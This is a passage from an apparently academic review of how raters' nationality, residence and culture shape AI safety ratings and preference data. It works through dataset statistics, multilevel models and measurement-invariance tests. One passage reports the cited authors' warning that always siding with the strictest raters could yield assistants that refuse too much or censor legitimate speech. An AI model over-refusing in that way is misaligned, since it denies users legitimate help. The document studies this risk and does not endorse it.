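If each country's raters did a proportionate share of the work, people in the United States judged about 40% of the whole dataset. In the general part, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together supplied 89% of the raters. The table lists 77 countries and regions, but the United Kingdom and Greece each appear twice under different codes, so the real number is at most 75.

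The table also can't show whose ratings were kept. Three to five people rated each comparison, and Wang and colleagues kept only the three ratings that agreed most closely. They also dropped comparisons on which those three still differed widely. Suppose four Americans prefer an answer that gives 988, the US crisis line, and one Australian strongly objects. This procedure would discard the Australian's rating, and the final data would look unanimous.

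That example couldn't come from this dataset, because its raters had instructions to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The guidelines list "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?" as a question to skip. Raters also skipped unsafe requests. A reward model trained on the dataset would have to extend what it learned from other topics to crisis lines, so the 57.3% figure is weak evidence about where a safety default came from.

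Wang and colleagues also note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through suppliers. The 40 people who rated answers for InstructGPT are therefore a poor guide to who rates answers for those companies' newer models.

### Raters abroad, instructions from the United States

Even when most raters are not American, they can still be applying standards that Americans wrote. Researchers at OpenAI, a company based in San Francisco, wrote the instructions for InstructGPT's raters and used a shared chat room to answer their questions about difficult cases.

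Ouyang and colleagues chose raters partly for agreeing with the researchers' own judgments. Candidates marked which texts were sensitive and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on each task, though they didn't apply the cutoff strictly. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of 7, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about these topics and groups because, for legal reasons, it couldn't hire contractors by demographic group.

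The screening probably made the pool's judgments less varied than an outsider would expect from the nationality figures alone. A Bangladeshi candidate whose views on sensitive speech differed sharply from those of OpenAI's staff was less likely to get the job.

Rating instructions written by Americans don't necessarily produce American defaults. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI reminded raters that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" might not be the US president. It also told them to mark down answers that promoted illegal activity, but the published excerpt of the instructions doesn't specify which country's law applies. A rater in Manila could have used Philippine law, American law or the law of wherever they guessed the user lived. Experiments would be needed to show whether guidelines like these outweigh raters' own habits.

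### Eight datasets from 1,062 records

Researchers can avoid relying on companies' disclosures by using datasets that record each rater's background alongside the ratings, but few exist. Saakyan and colleagues followed citations from well-known safety datasets and searched major AI conferences for the terms "culture", "dataset" and "safety". Of the 1,062 candidate records they found, only eight had both demographic information, such as age and gender, and geographic information about the raters.

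A search like this also returns papers that contain no safety dataset, so the result doesn't mean that fewer than 1% of safety datasets document their raters. Still, eight is a small number for a search designed to find exactly this information. HelpSteer3-Preference wouldn't qualify based on its country table, which gives totals and doesn't link a rater's country to age or gender.

The eight datasets also record geography in different ways:

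| Dataset | Raters | Countries of birth | Countries of residence | Countries of nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | 636 | 50 | 2 | 40 |
| CulturalFrames | 379 | 10 | 22 | 10 |
| PRISM | 1,303 | 69 | 34 | not recorded |
| DICES-990 | 119 | not recorded | 2 | not recorded |
| NLPositionality | 505 | not recorded | 11 | not recorded |
| D3 | 4,309 | not recorded | 21 | not recorded |
| CREHate | 1,039 | not recorded | not recorded | 5 |
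| Severity | 1,416 | not recorded | 8 | not recorded |

NLPositionality records the country where each rater has lived longest. Its raters named 16 countries, but 97% of the raters belong to a single cultural zone, a group of countries with similar average answers in the World Values Survey. None of the eight datasets balances its raters by both cultural background and demographics.

### Nationality, birth and residence

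How international a rater pool appears depends on whether a researcher looks at country of residence, country of birth or nationality. In DIVE, a set of safety ratings for AI-generated images, all 636 raters in the table lived in Britain or the United States, but they were born in 50 countries and held 40 nationalities.

Saakyan and colleagues wanted the variable that best captures a rater's cultural values. They prefer country of longest residence or country of birth to current residence, because a recent immigrant may not have had time to absorb local values. They also prefer country of birth to nationality, because some people have several nationalities and may report whichever one earns the highest pay on crowd-work sites. The researchers state no preference between country of longest residence and country of birth.

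Researchers assigned raters to cultural zones in different ways and compared how well each version predicted the safety ratings. They used the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity; lower scores are better. In the DIVE dataset, zones based on birthplace lowered the AIC by 7.5 compared with ignoring culture, while zones based on nationality raised it by 7.0. In PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, zones based on birthplace lowered it by 7.3 and zones based on current residence lowered it by 4.2.

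The case against nationality is fairly clear, but it rests on one dataset whose raters all lived in two countries. Birth has only a small advantage over residence. The evidence for longest residence is even weaker because it comes from NLPositionality, where longest residence and current residence both did worse than ignoring culture. Nearly everyone was in one zone, so there was little for either to predict.

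For jurisdictional defaults, such as which hotlines and laws an assistant mentions, a rater's current residence is likely to matter more than their country of birth. A rater who grew up in Manila and moved to Chicago three years ago may keep a Filipino sense of when a headache needs a doctor, but will probably know the American emergency number and something about Illinois employment law. Nationality seems the least useful guide to either a rater's attitudes or their local knowledge, since a passport holder may never have lived in the country that issued it. A developer who wants to study these influences needs to record both country of birth and current residence.

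### A minimum record for a dataset

Saakyan and colleagues recommend recording cultural background as well as age, gender and ethnicity. To investigate a jurisdictional default, a researcher would also need to know what the raters' instructions were and what happened to their ratings afterwards. A minimum record could contain the following:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Country of birth and of longest residence | The individual country, in one standard code |
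| Current residence | The country and years lived there, plus the state or province where laws differ |
| Nationality | Optional, with room for more than one |
| Age, gender and ethnicity | Broad bands, with an option not to answer |
| Identifiers | A random code for each rater and each item, attached to every rating |
| Amount of work | Ratings from each country, before and after filtering |
| Recruitment | The supplier, the screening test and the share of raters who answered the background questions |
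| Guidelines | The full text, date and version, and who wrote them and in which country |
| Law | The country whose law raters should use to decide what is illegal, or an instruction to use the user's |

The record should name countries because larger groupings can hide differences in law. The cultural map that Saakyan and colleagues use places the Philippines in the Latin America zone with Guatemala. That grouping may make sense for values, but the two countries have different courts and helplines. Researchers can convert countries into zones later, but they can't recover the countries if only the zones were recorded.

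Each rater needs a permanent ID so that researchers can separate one person's habits from a national pattern. NLPositionality identifies only sessions, so one person could appear as several raters. The version of the guidelines that raters followed also matters. While collecting InstructGPT's training data, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Someone who compared the two sets of ratings without knowing this could mistake the change in instructions for a difference between raters.

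More detail about raters makes them easier to identify, a risk that Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge. The InstructGPT survey had one Zimbabwean respondent. If OpenAI had attached nationality to every rating, anyone who knew of a Zimbabwean on the team might have been able to read that person's judgments on sexual, violent or political material, even if a random code replaced their name. Adding an age band and a gender would make a wrong guess less likely.

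A developer can reduce the risk by publishing totals for each country, combining countries with very few raters, and giving individual records only to researchers who agree to protect them. Combining countries hides detail about the smallest groups, which are often those about which least is known. The guidelines and the law they assume contain nothing about individual raters, so a developer could publish both even if it released nothing else from the record.

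## Measuring whether raters from different countries judge safety differently

To measure whether country affects safety judgments, researchers have people in several countries rate the same material, then use a statistical model to separate the influence of country from the habits of individual raters. Comparing each country's average rating isn't enough, because one country's raters may have seen worse material or may include a few unusually strict people.

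### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, raters from every country rate the same items. If Indian raters call a conversation unsafe more often than American raters do, the conversation can't explain the difference, because both groups read it. In a nested design, each country's raters rate a separate set of items, so a difference in ratings could come from the raters or the items.

CulturalFrames, one of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analyzed, is nested, meaning that raters from each culture judged a separate set of AI-generated images for stereotypes. If one group reports more stereotypes, its members may be more sensitive to them, or the image generators may have produced more stereotypical images for that culture. PRISM has a similar problem because each person rated their own conversation with a chatbot, so no two people judged the same item.

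A crossed study doesn't need every rater to see every item. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), the study behind the D3 dataset, had each participant rate 40 of 4,554 online comments. At least three participants from each of eight world regions rated every comment.

### Building the model

Saakyan and colleagues start with a model that ignores country:

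rating = intercept + rater effect + item effect + error

In symbols, this is H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij, where H_ij is the rating that person i gave to item j. The intercept, β₀, is the overall average. The rater effect, u_i, is how much higher or lower than average person i rates everything, and the item effect, v_j, is how much higher or lower than average everyone rates item j. The error, ε_ij, is whatever remains, such as the effect of a joke that bothers one rater or a careless click. This kind of regression, which separates variation due to items, individual raters and groups of raters, is called a multilevel model.

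In D3, ratings run from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), and the intercept is about 1. Differences in raters' general strictness account for about 22% of the variation in ratings, differences among comments and among their topics account for another 22%, and the rest is error. For datasets with yes-or-no ratings, the researchers use the same kind of sum to predict the log odds that a person calls an item unsafe.

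They then add terms for groups of raters:

\+ age, gender and ethnicity

\+ cultural zone

\+ cultural zone × age, gender and ethnicity

The cultural zone term raises or lowers every rating from people in that zone by the same amount. When age, gender and ethnicity are already in the model, it captures only the differences between zones that they don't explain. The interaction terms in the last line allow the effect of age, gender or ethnicity to differ between zones. In D3, for example, women in the English-speaking zone rated comments 0.26 points more offensive than men did, while women in the Confucian zone rated them 0.28 points less offensive than men did.

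### Deciding whether country matters

Adding a term to a model nearly always improves its fit a little, even if the term is meaningless. A likelihood ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It measures fit with the log-likelihood, which reflects how probable the actual ratings are under the model.

DICES-990, a set of chatbot conversations rated in the United States and India, is a simple example because comparing the two countries adds only one term to the model. Adding that term raised the log-likelihood from −6,189.80 to −6,185.69. The test statistic is twice the increase, or about 8.2. If country made no difference, a value at least that large would occur about four times in a thousand.

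The AIC is twice the number of quantities the model estimates, minus twice the log-likelihood. One extra term adds 2 and the better fit subtracts 8.2, so the AIC falls by 6.2.

The reduction in rater variance is more useful for judging how large the country effect is. The two test results don't show this, because with enough ratings even a tiny difference will pass both tests. If country partly explains why some people are stricter than others, adding it to the model leaves less unexplained variation between raters. In DICES-990, that variation fell by 7.61%.

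### Results from eight datasets

| Dataset | What people judged | Design | AIC change from adding cultural zone | Reduction in rater variance | AIC change when demographics are already included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3 | Offensiveness of online comments | Crossed | −195.93 | 5.22% | −179.88 |
| Severity | How upsetting types of harmful content are | Crossed | −41.68 | 3.26% | −40.95 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | Crossed | −6.23 | 7.61% | −5.86 |
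| CREHate | Hate speech | Crossed | +0.38 | 0.40% | −5.12 |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI images | Nested | −41.62 | 18.43% | −41.19 |
| PRISM | Safety of the rater's own chatbot conversation | One rater per item | −7.26 | 1.42% | −3.97 |
| DIVE | Harmfulness of AI images | Not balanced by culture | −7.52 | 2.56% | +8.35 |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | Not balanced by culture | +4.37 | 1.72% | +3.62 |

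Including cultural zone significantly improved model fit in six of the eight datasets, with AIC changes from −6.23 to −195.93, but did not in CREHate or NLPositionality. The NLPositionality result is weak evidence because nearly all of that dataset's raters came from a single zone.

The AIC changes don't show in which dataset culture matters more. Culture explains a smaller share of the differences between raters in D3 than in DICES-990, even though the AIC change is about 30 times as large. The D3 model used 139,184 ratings from 4,075 people, while the DICES-990 model used 15,000 ratings from 119 people, so the same effect is much easier to detect in D3.

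On average, cultural zone reduced rater variance by 5.08%, about the same as the 5.25% for demographics. The cultural zone average falls to 3.2% without CulturalFrames, whose nested design makes its result the hardest to interpret.

When the model already included demographics, adding cultural zone still improved the fit in six datasets, but CREHate replaced DIVE among the six. Zone no longer helped in DIVE, probably because all its raters lived in Britain or the United States and their ethnicity already provided much of the same information as their birthplace. Adding interactions improved the fit only in D3, the one dataset that balanced age and gender within each region.

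The results also depend on how researchers group countries. Saakyan and colleagues repeated the analysis with four broad quadrants of the World Values Survey map instead of zones. CREHate then showed an effect even without demographic variables in the model (AIC −8.08), and the effect in PRISM disappeared (AIC +4.72). The count of six out of eight therefore understates the evidence from D3, Severity and DICES-990 and overstates the evidence from the other datasets.

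### Country compared with individual differences

In D3, people in the African-Islamic zone rated the same comments 0.30 points more offensive than people in the English-speaking zone did. People in the Latin American zone rated them 0.29 points higher than the English-speaking zone, and people in the Confucian zone rated them 0.19 points lower. The standard deviation between people in the same zone was about 0.64 points, which is larger than the 0.49-point gap between the highest and lowest zones.

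These figures imply that a randomly chosen rater from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than one from the English-speaking zone about 63% of the time. If country made no difference, it would be 50%.

The gap in DICES-990 was slightly larger. For the same conversation, an Indian rater's odds of calling it unsafe were about 2.9 times an American's, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 5.8. Individuals also varied more, so a randomly chosen Indian rater had about a 66% chance of being stricter than a randomly chosen American.

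Adjusting for age, gender and ethnicity raised the odds ratio in DICES-990 to about 6, but also widened the interval to between 1.8 and 21. All the Indian raters belonged to one ethnic category, so the model can separate country from ethnicity only by using Asian raters in the United States. The data support a difference between the two groups of raters much better than they support any particular figure for the effect of country alone.

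A developer who hires three raters can't learn much about their judgments from their nationalities. Nationality is more informative in a pool of thousands, because individual differences largely cancel out in the average while a shared national tendency does not.

### Where the 10% estimate comes from

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated that about 10% of items are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters from exactly one quadrant of the values map would judge them unsafe. The map's two axes run from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression values.

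For each item, the researchers counted how many raters in each quadrant called it unsafe. On most of the graded scales, they treated any rating above the lowest as unsafe. They ignored a quadrant if it had fewer than three ratings for the item or if its raters were all of one gender, one age group or, in some datasets, one ethnicity.

They then estimated the probability that most people in the quadrant would call the item unsafe. The estimate accounts for sample size, so three votes out of three count for less than thirty out of thirty. They multiplied this probability for one quadrant by the probabilities that most people in each of the other quadrants would call the item safe, and classed the item as culturally sensitive if the product was above 0.5.

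One comment in D3 expressed disgust at the Roman Catholic Church and asked how many decades it would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from the secular, self-expression quadrant found it offensive, but all five from the traditional, self-expression quadrant did. Those two sets of votes give a score of 0.98.

An item can also pass the 0.5 cutoff on much weaker evidence. For example, it scores 0.64 if two of three raters in one quadrant call it unsafe and none of three in another do. If there were only two quadrants with three raters each, and every rater had the same one-in-three chance of calling an item unsafe, the rule would still class the item as culturally sensitive about 19% of the time. With eight raters in each quadrant, it would do so about 13% of the time. So some of the 10% is probably due to chance. Researchers could measure how much by shuffling raters among the quadrants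 and repeating the calculation.

The average estimate across six datasets falls quickly as the cutoff gets stricter, from 10.5% at 0.5 to 3.4% at 0.7 and 0.4% at 0.9. The estimate for DICES-990 falls less than most, from 13.1% of conversations at 0.5 to 7.5% at 0.7. DICES-990 also has about 52 ratings per conversation, so chance affects its estimate less.

The average also doesn't show which raters a developer would need to add. In DICES-990, an all-American pool would miss the 107 conversations (10.8%) that only the Indian raters judged unsafe, while an all-Indian pool would miss 23 (2.3%). In D3, a pool without raters from the secular, survival quadrant would miss 12 of 4,453 comments.

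A "missed" item isn't necessarily dangerous, either. Saakyan and colleagues warn that developers who always side with the group that calls something unsafe could build assistants that refuse too much or censor legitimate speech. For example, blocking the comment about the Catholic Church would protect some readers from offense but prevent others from criticizing an institution.

### Moral concerns

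Davani and colleagues recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries through one platform. Average offensiveness ratings were highest in their Arab Culture region, at 1.19, and lowest in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), at 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender and socioeconomic status one at a time.

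Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, and the others used their own understanding. Regional differences were somewhat smaller among participants who had the definition, but they were still significant. Clearer guidelines may therefore reduce the effect of country without removing it.

The same data provide the best evidence against giving country too much weight. In the researchers' model, individual differences explained 39.5% of the variance in ratings, while country explained 2.9% and region 0.7%. In Saakyan and colleagues' model of the same dataset, individual differences explained less of the variance, 22%, but still far more than geography did.

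To explain the individual differences, Davani and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of them, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), partly accounted for the differences between regions. The researchers then split each person's care score into their country's average and their distance from it. A person who scored one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a clearly significant result. The country average had no significant effect.

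Davani and colleagues show that people from the same country disagree a great deal and that moral concerns predict some of that disagreement. Their results don't establish their broader conclusion that moral values matter far more than geography. The estimated effect of a country's average care score was larger, at 0.27 points, but it was imprecise because the study covered only 21 countries. The 39.5% also includes every lasting difference between people, such as a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, as well as differences in their morals. A developer who wants a range of judgments would still do well to ask raters about their values as well as their country.

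The researchers also compared their ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. The scores matched majority opinion best in Latin America and the Arab region, and worst in Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that companies rely on crowd workers in the Global South. Another is that the tool generally gives high toxicity scores, so it would tend to match stricter raters whoever supplied its training data.

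### Social position

Differences between countries could also reflect differences in education, income or religion. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, tested this explanation using answers from 50,116 people in 30 countries who took part in the European Social Survey. They asked ten language models the same questions about values and opinions, and scored how closely each person's answers matched each model's.

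Country alone explained between 7.3% and 27.8% of the variation in these scores, depending on the model. Fifteen social characteristics, including education, income, occupation and religion, together explained no more than country did. When the researchers reweighted the national samples to have similar social profiles, the gaps between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294.

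Country mattered less on a narrower set of 21 questions about personal values. For most of the models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, it explained much less than the social characteristics did. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to the wider set of questions may reflect a country's political climate and media. If so, a rater's country could matter much more for some safety topics than for others, perhaps more for questions about public policy than for insults.

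The study measured agreement with AI models' survey answers, so its percentages don't apply to safety ratings. Each score also averages a person's answers to dozens of questions, which removes much of the noise in a single rating. That alone could make country look more important than it does in D3. The study matters here mainly because it shows that, at least in Europe, differences between countries aren't simply due to differences in social make-up.

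### Other things that vary with country

Researchers often can't recruit raters the same way in every country. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) describes recruiting CREHate's Australian, British and South African raters through Prolific, its American raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk and its Singaporean raters through Tictag. CREHate's clearest effect came from a quadrant in which Singapore appears to be the only country, so the effect could come from Singaporean judgments or from the kind of person who works on Tictag.

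DICES-990 is better designed in this respect because it drew raters from two pools in both countries. *DICES Dataset* (2023) reports 173 raters and 60 to 70 ratings per conversation. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, analyzed a matching set of 990 conversations, using a distance that is zero when two raters give identical answers to all 24 safety questions:

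| | Average distance between raters in the US | Average distance between raters in India |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 | 0.0183 | 0.0454 |
| Pool 2 | 0.0433 | 0.0817 |

Indian raters disagreed with one another more than American raters did in both pools. But Americans in Pool 2 disagreed with one another about as much as Indians in Pool 1, so a researcher who had recruited only those two groups would have seen almost no difference in consistency between the countries. Recruitment may therefore affect such comparisons, but these figures aren't a reliable estimate of how much, because Pool 2 had just 12 people from each country and the overall difference between pools wasn't statistically significant.

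Individual raters weren't always consistent either. Aroyo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 of the same people four months later. Eleven contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. If raters in one country have less time per item or worse working conditions, the resulting carelessness could look like a cultural difference.

*DIASAFETY-CC*, by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, has the largest national gap but the weakest comparison. Three people from Nigeria and three from India rated 1,095 English chatbot exchanges that already had safety labels. The original labels marked 46% of the exchanges as unsafe, and the new combined labels marked 88%. The original label and all six new ratings agreed on only 32.6%.

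Ajayi and colleagues treat the original labels as the judgments of Western raters, but classifiers produced the labels in two of the five categories, which contain just over half the exchanges. The classifier labels don't explain the gap, because in the three categories with human labels the unsafe share rose even further, from 49% to 95%. They do undermine the comparison that matters most here, on chatbots giving medical and other professional advice, where a classifier originally marked 36% of exchanges unsafe and the new raters marked 81%.

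The two groups of raters also worked under different conditions. According to *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), the original raters earned about $25 an hour and were classed as native English speakers based on their location. The Nigerian and Indian raters were unpaid volunteers who attended a training session and had to write a reason for every label. Having to give reasons may have led them to look harder for faults. They often marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot hadn't challenged an offensive message, which could reflect their culture, their training or both. Ajayi and colleagues also counted a three-three split as unsafe, which raised the combined figure.

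Three raters are too few to represent a country, no matter how many exchanges they read. If raters vary as much as they do in D3, the difference between two groups of three has a standard error of about 0.52 points, which is larger than the widest gap between D3's cultural zones. The three Nigerians barely agreed with one another (kappa of 0.19), while the three Indians agreed more (0.42).

### Designing a fairer comparison

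Once each person has rated a few dozen items, adding raters helps more than adding items. Based on D3's figures, a study would need about 70 raters in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.30 points. Finding out which features of a country matter, such as its average concern for care, also requires many countries.

| What can vary with country | How to separate it from country |
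|---|---|
| Recruitment platform | Use the same platform everywhere, or at least two in every country |
| Pay | Match pay to local wages, and vary it at random within each country |
| Language | Record fluency, and give some bilingual raters the items in both languages |
| Age, gender and education | Set the same quotas in every country |
| Training and instructions | Use identical materials, and give a random half of raters in each country a fuller definition |
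| Time and working conditions | Set the same workload, record time per item and repeat some items later |
| Ethnicity and migration | Recruit several ethnic groups in each country, including people born elsewhere |

Davani and colleagues followed several of these practices. They used one platform, set limits on the mix of ages and genders in each region, paid above local market rates and removed people who failed simple test questions. They also required a high level of English, so their Egyptian participants may not be typical of Egyptians. This is less of a problem for a study of AI training, because companies that need English ratings also hire people who read English well.

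### Strictness and local knowledge

Most of these datasets measure offensiveness, hate speech or general harm, not whether raters know which employment law applies in Leeds or which crisis line works in Melbourne. An Indian rater may find an insult more offensive than an American rater does, but that isn't evidence that the two would choose different crisis lines.

The benchmark *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) comes closer. Its raters judge whether an answer encourages or helps with serious harm, lawbreaking or physical danger, based on the laws and social norms of the country the answer is meant for. Outside suppliers provided some raters, while regional partners recruited volunteers in Taiwan, Pakistan and Bangladesh, so differences between countries could again partly reflect how raters were recruited. Because the instructions specify the country, the benchmark also can't show which country raters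 would assume if they weren't told.

The cultural zone term in Saakyan and colleagues' model measures overall strictness rather than a preference for one country's rules. If Indian raters score every answer one point more harmful than Americans do, both groups still rank the answers in the same order, so a reward model trained on comparisons would learn the same thing from either group. In practice, stricter raters may object more to a risky answer than to a refusal, which would make an assistant more cautious. But strictness alone would not lead raters to prefer the US crisis line, 988, to the British one, 116 123.

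To test for that preference, a researcher could write several versions of the same answer, each with a different country's crisis line, and leave the user's location out of the prompt. Americans, Britons and Australians would all rate every version. The model would then need one more term:

rating = intercept + rater effect + item effect + rater's country + home match + error

Home match equals 1 when the answer uses a service from the rater's country and 0 when it uses one from another country. Its coefficient measures how much raters favor their own country's service, after allowing for how strict they are and how good each version is. The same design would work for questions about employment law or tax, with each version of an answer applying a different country's rules.

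## Checking that raters from different countries are answering the same question

Suppose British and American raters judge the same chatbot answers, and the British raters call one answer harmful more often. They may think worse of the answer. They may instead understand "harmful" differently, perhaps counting anything illegal while the Americans count only what could injure someone. Or the two groups may think equally badly of the answer but use the scale differently, with one group giving the top score freely and the other reserving it for the worst answers.

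A multilevel model can't separate real differences in judgment from differences in how raters understood a word or used the scale, because its country term combines all three. A developer would want to keep real differences in judgment, but rewrite the instructions if raters understood a word differently and adjust the scores if they used the scale differently.

People disagree about what terms like "hate speech" cover. For *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) collected 98 definitions of hate speech, interviewed seven researchers and asked ten specialists to sort the resulting themes. The specialists' categories included the speaker, the target, the speaker's intent and the effect of the words. Two raters can agree on the facts about a comment but label it differently because one considers intent and the other effect.

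Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Asking the same rater twice won't reveal these differences, because each rater can apply their own meaning consistently. A shared definition helps somewhat, as Davani and colleagues found, but raters may still interpret it differently.

### Levels of measurement invariance

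A question or scale has measurement invariance if it relates to the thing measured in the same way in every group. To test for it, researchers need several questions about the same thing. For example, they could ask raters whether a chatbot's answer might injure someone, encourage a crime, mislead the user or cause distress. They then fit a factor model, which explains the scores on all these questions by a trait that nobody observes directly:

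x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here x is a rater's score on one question, and the trait is how harmful the rater thinks the answer is. The loading is how many points the score is expected to rise when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero, and the error is the difference between the actual score and the score expected from the trait.

Suppose that on one question American raters have an intercept of 0.5 and a loading of 1. If they consider an answer's harmfulness to be 2, their expected score is 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 2.5. Australian raters who consider the answer equally harmful, and have the same loading but an intercept of 1, have an expected score of 3. If they had the American intercept but a loading of 0.5, their expected score would be 1.5.

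Researchers add requirements one at a time and check whether the model's fit gets significantly worse:

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which trait | Only whether raters organize the subject in the same way |
| Metric, or weak | The loadings as well | Relationships and differences, such as how much worse each group thinks one answer is than another |
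| Scalar, or strong | The intercepts as well | Each country's average |
| Strict | The amount of error as well | How reliable the scores are, and raw scores without a factor model |

A claim that one country's raters see more harm on average requires scalar invariance. If only metric invariance holds, the difference in averages could come from differences in the intercepts rather than in how much harm the raters see.

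Sang and Stanton ran this sequence on 170 people who had judged social media posts using a hate speech questionnaire, comparing the 143 aged 18 to 33 with the 27 who were older. Requiring equal loadings didn't significantly worsen the fit (p = 0.36), and neither did requiring equal intercepts (p = 0.82). Only the strict level failed (p ≈ 0.00003).

Sang and Stanton's test doesn't support their conclusion that older raters hold different beliefs about content that advocates violence or makes groundless accusations, because a failure at the strict level concerns how scattered the scores are, not whether they are higher or lower. The test also doesn't show that the two age groups agree, since with only 27 older participants, the earlier tests could easily have missed a difference in loadings or intercepts. The same problem would affect a study with hundreds of Americans and only a few dozen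 raters from each of the other countries, and a developer could mistake the lack of data for proof that the scale works everywhere.

### When one item works differently

Sometimes a set of questions works well overall, but one item does not. Differential item functioning (DIF) occurs when two groups with the same underlying judgment still answer one item differently. For a yes-or-no safety label, researchers often start from this formula:

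P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Theta (θ) is a rater's general readiness to call answers unsafe. The item's threshold, b, is the value of θ at which a rater is equally likely to choose "safe" and "unsafe". The parameter a sets how sharply the probability of choosing "unsafe" rises around that threshold. An item has differential item functioning (DIF) if a or b differs between groups.

An AI assistant might advise someone nervous about walking home at night to carry pepper spray. In Britain, an ordinary person who followed this advice would be committing a crime, because section 5 of the Firearms Act 1968 prohibits weapons designed to discharge a noxious liquid or gas. Every US state lets adults carry pepper spray for self-defense, although states set their own limits, such as California's restriction on canister size.

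In an invented example, a is 1.5, and an American and a British rater are equally cautious in general, with θ = 0.5 for both. The item's threshold is 1.0 for American raters and 0.2 for British raters.

American rater: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (0.5 − 1.0))) = 1 / (1 + exp(0.75)) = 32%

British rater: 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × (0.5 − 0.2))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.45)) = 61%

The British rater's odds of flagging the answer are 3.3 times the American's. Because a is the same for both, that ratio would hold at any level of general caution.

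Writers of school examinations often drop items with DIF, since a mathematics question that is harder for one of two equally able groups of students is probably testing something besides mathematics. But dropping the pepper spray item would be a mistake. British raters flag it more often because the advice is illegal in Britain, and a study of jurisdictional defaults should capture that difference. Deleting every item like it would make British and American raters seem to agree about the law.

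Other items can produce the same statistics merely because raters understand a word differently. If the answer had told the user to carry a torch, British raters would have thought of a flashlight, while some Americans might have pictured a flame and called the advice dangerous. The developer should reword that item, but the flagging rates don't distinguish it from the pepper spray item, so someone has to ask the raters why they objected.

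Researchers can't tell from the data alone whether British raters are more lenient in general or every item has a higher threshold in Britain, because adding the same number to θ and to every b for British raters leaves all their probabilities unchanged. They get around this by choosing anchor items, which they assume work the same way in both countries. Advice about walking on a frozen lake would be a reasonable anchor, unlike advice about carrying a knife, because the danger of the ice doesn't depend on the law. If all the anchors concerned weapons, British raters would look cautious about everything, and the pepper spray item might show no DIF at all.

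### What survives in comparisons between two answers

General strictness doesn't change how a rater ranks answers, so much of this matters less for preference data. To see what does get through, split the score that raters from country g give answer A into three parts:

score = q_A − c_g + m_gA

The first part, q_A, is the quality that raters everywhere see in the answer. The second, c_g, is how strict raters from that country are about all answers. The third, m_gA, is any extra credit or penalty that they give this answer in particular. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores:

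score of A − score of B = (q_A − q_B) + (m_gA − m_gB)

The strictness term appears in both scores, so it cancels when they are compared. The raters' country can therefore affect what a reward model learns from the comparisons only through its interaction with the content of the answers.

In the following example, raters choose between advice to carry pepper spray and advice to carry a personal alarm. The scores are invented, except for the British penalty for pepper spray of 1.2, which is the logarithm of the 3.3 odds ratio above.

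| Raters | Pepper spray | Alarm | Gap | Share choosing pepper spray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 55% |
| American, stricter about everything | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 | 55% |
| British | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 27% |
| British, stricter about everything | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 27% |

A difference in loadings would remain when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. If one country's raters spread their scores twice as widely as another's, the gap between any two answers is twice as large. Those raters still rank the answers in the same order, but a reward model trained on their choices learns a stronger preference.

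The cultural zone effect that Saakyan and colleagues found would therefore largely disappear if the same people had compared pairs of answers. Their estimate of culturally sensitive items is closer to measuring an interaction, but general strictness can also produce such items. If 60% of Indian raters and 40% of American raters call a borderline conversation unsafe, it may count as sensitive even though both groups rank all the conversations in the same order. In DICES-990, the Indian raters' greater overall strictness could explain many of the conversations that only they judged unsafe, but not the 23 that only the Americans judged unsafe. Those 23 are better evidence of an interaction, unless they arose by chance.

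Strictness cancels only if the same rater judges both answers. If a developer collects separate scores from different raters and pairs them afterwards, an answer can win because a lenient rater happened to score it. Strictness also remains in any safety filter trained on plain "safe" and "unsafe" labels. On a scale with a fixed top, a very strict rater may give two bad answers the same worst score, so the scores don't show which was worse. The c_g term also can't describe raters who are strict about risky answers but not about refusals.

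### Tests and the data they need

| Method | What it examines | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-group factor analysis | Loadings and intercepts | Several questions about each answer and roughly 200 raters per country | Exact equality almost always fails with many countries |
| DIF tests | Individual items | Shared items, trusted anchors and about 100 raters per country | The result depends on the anchors |
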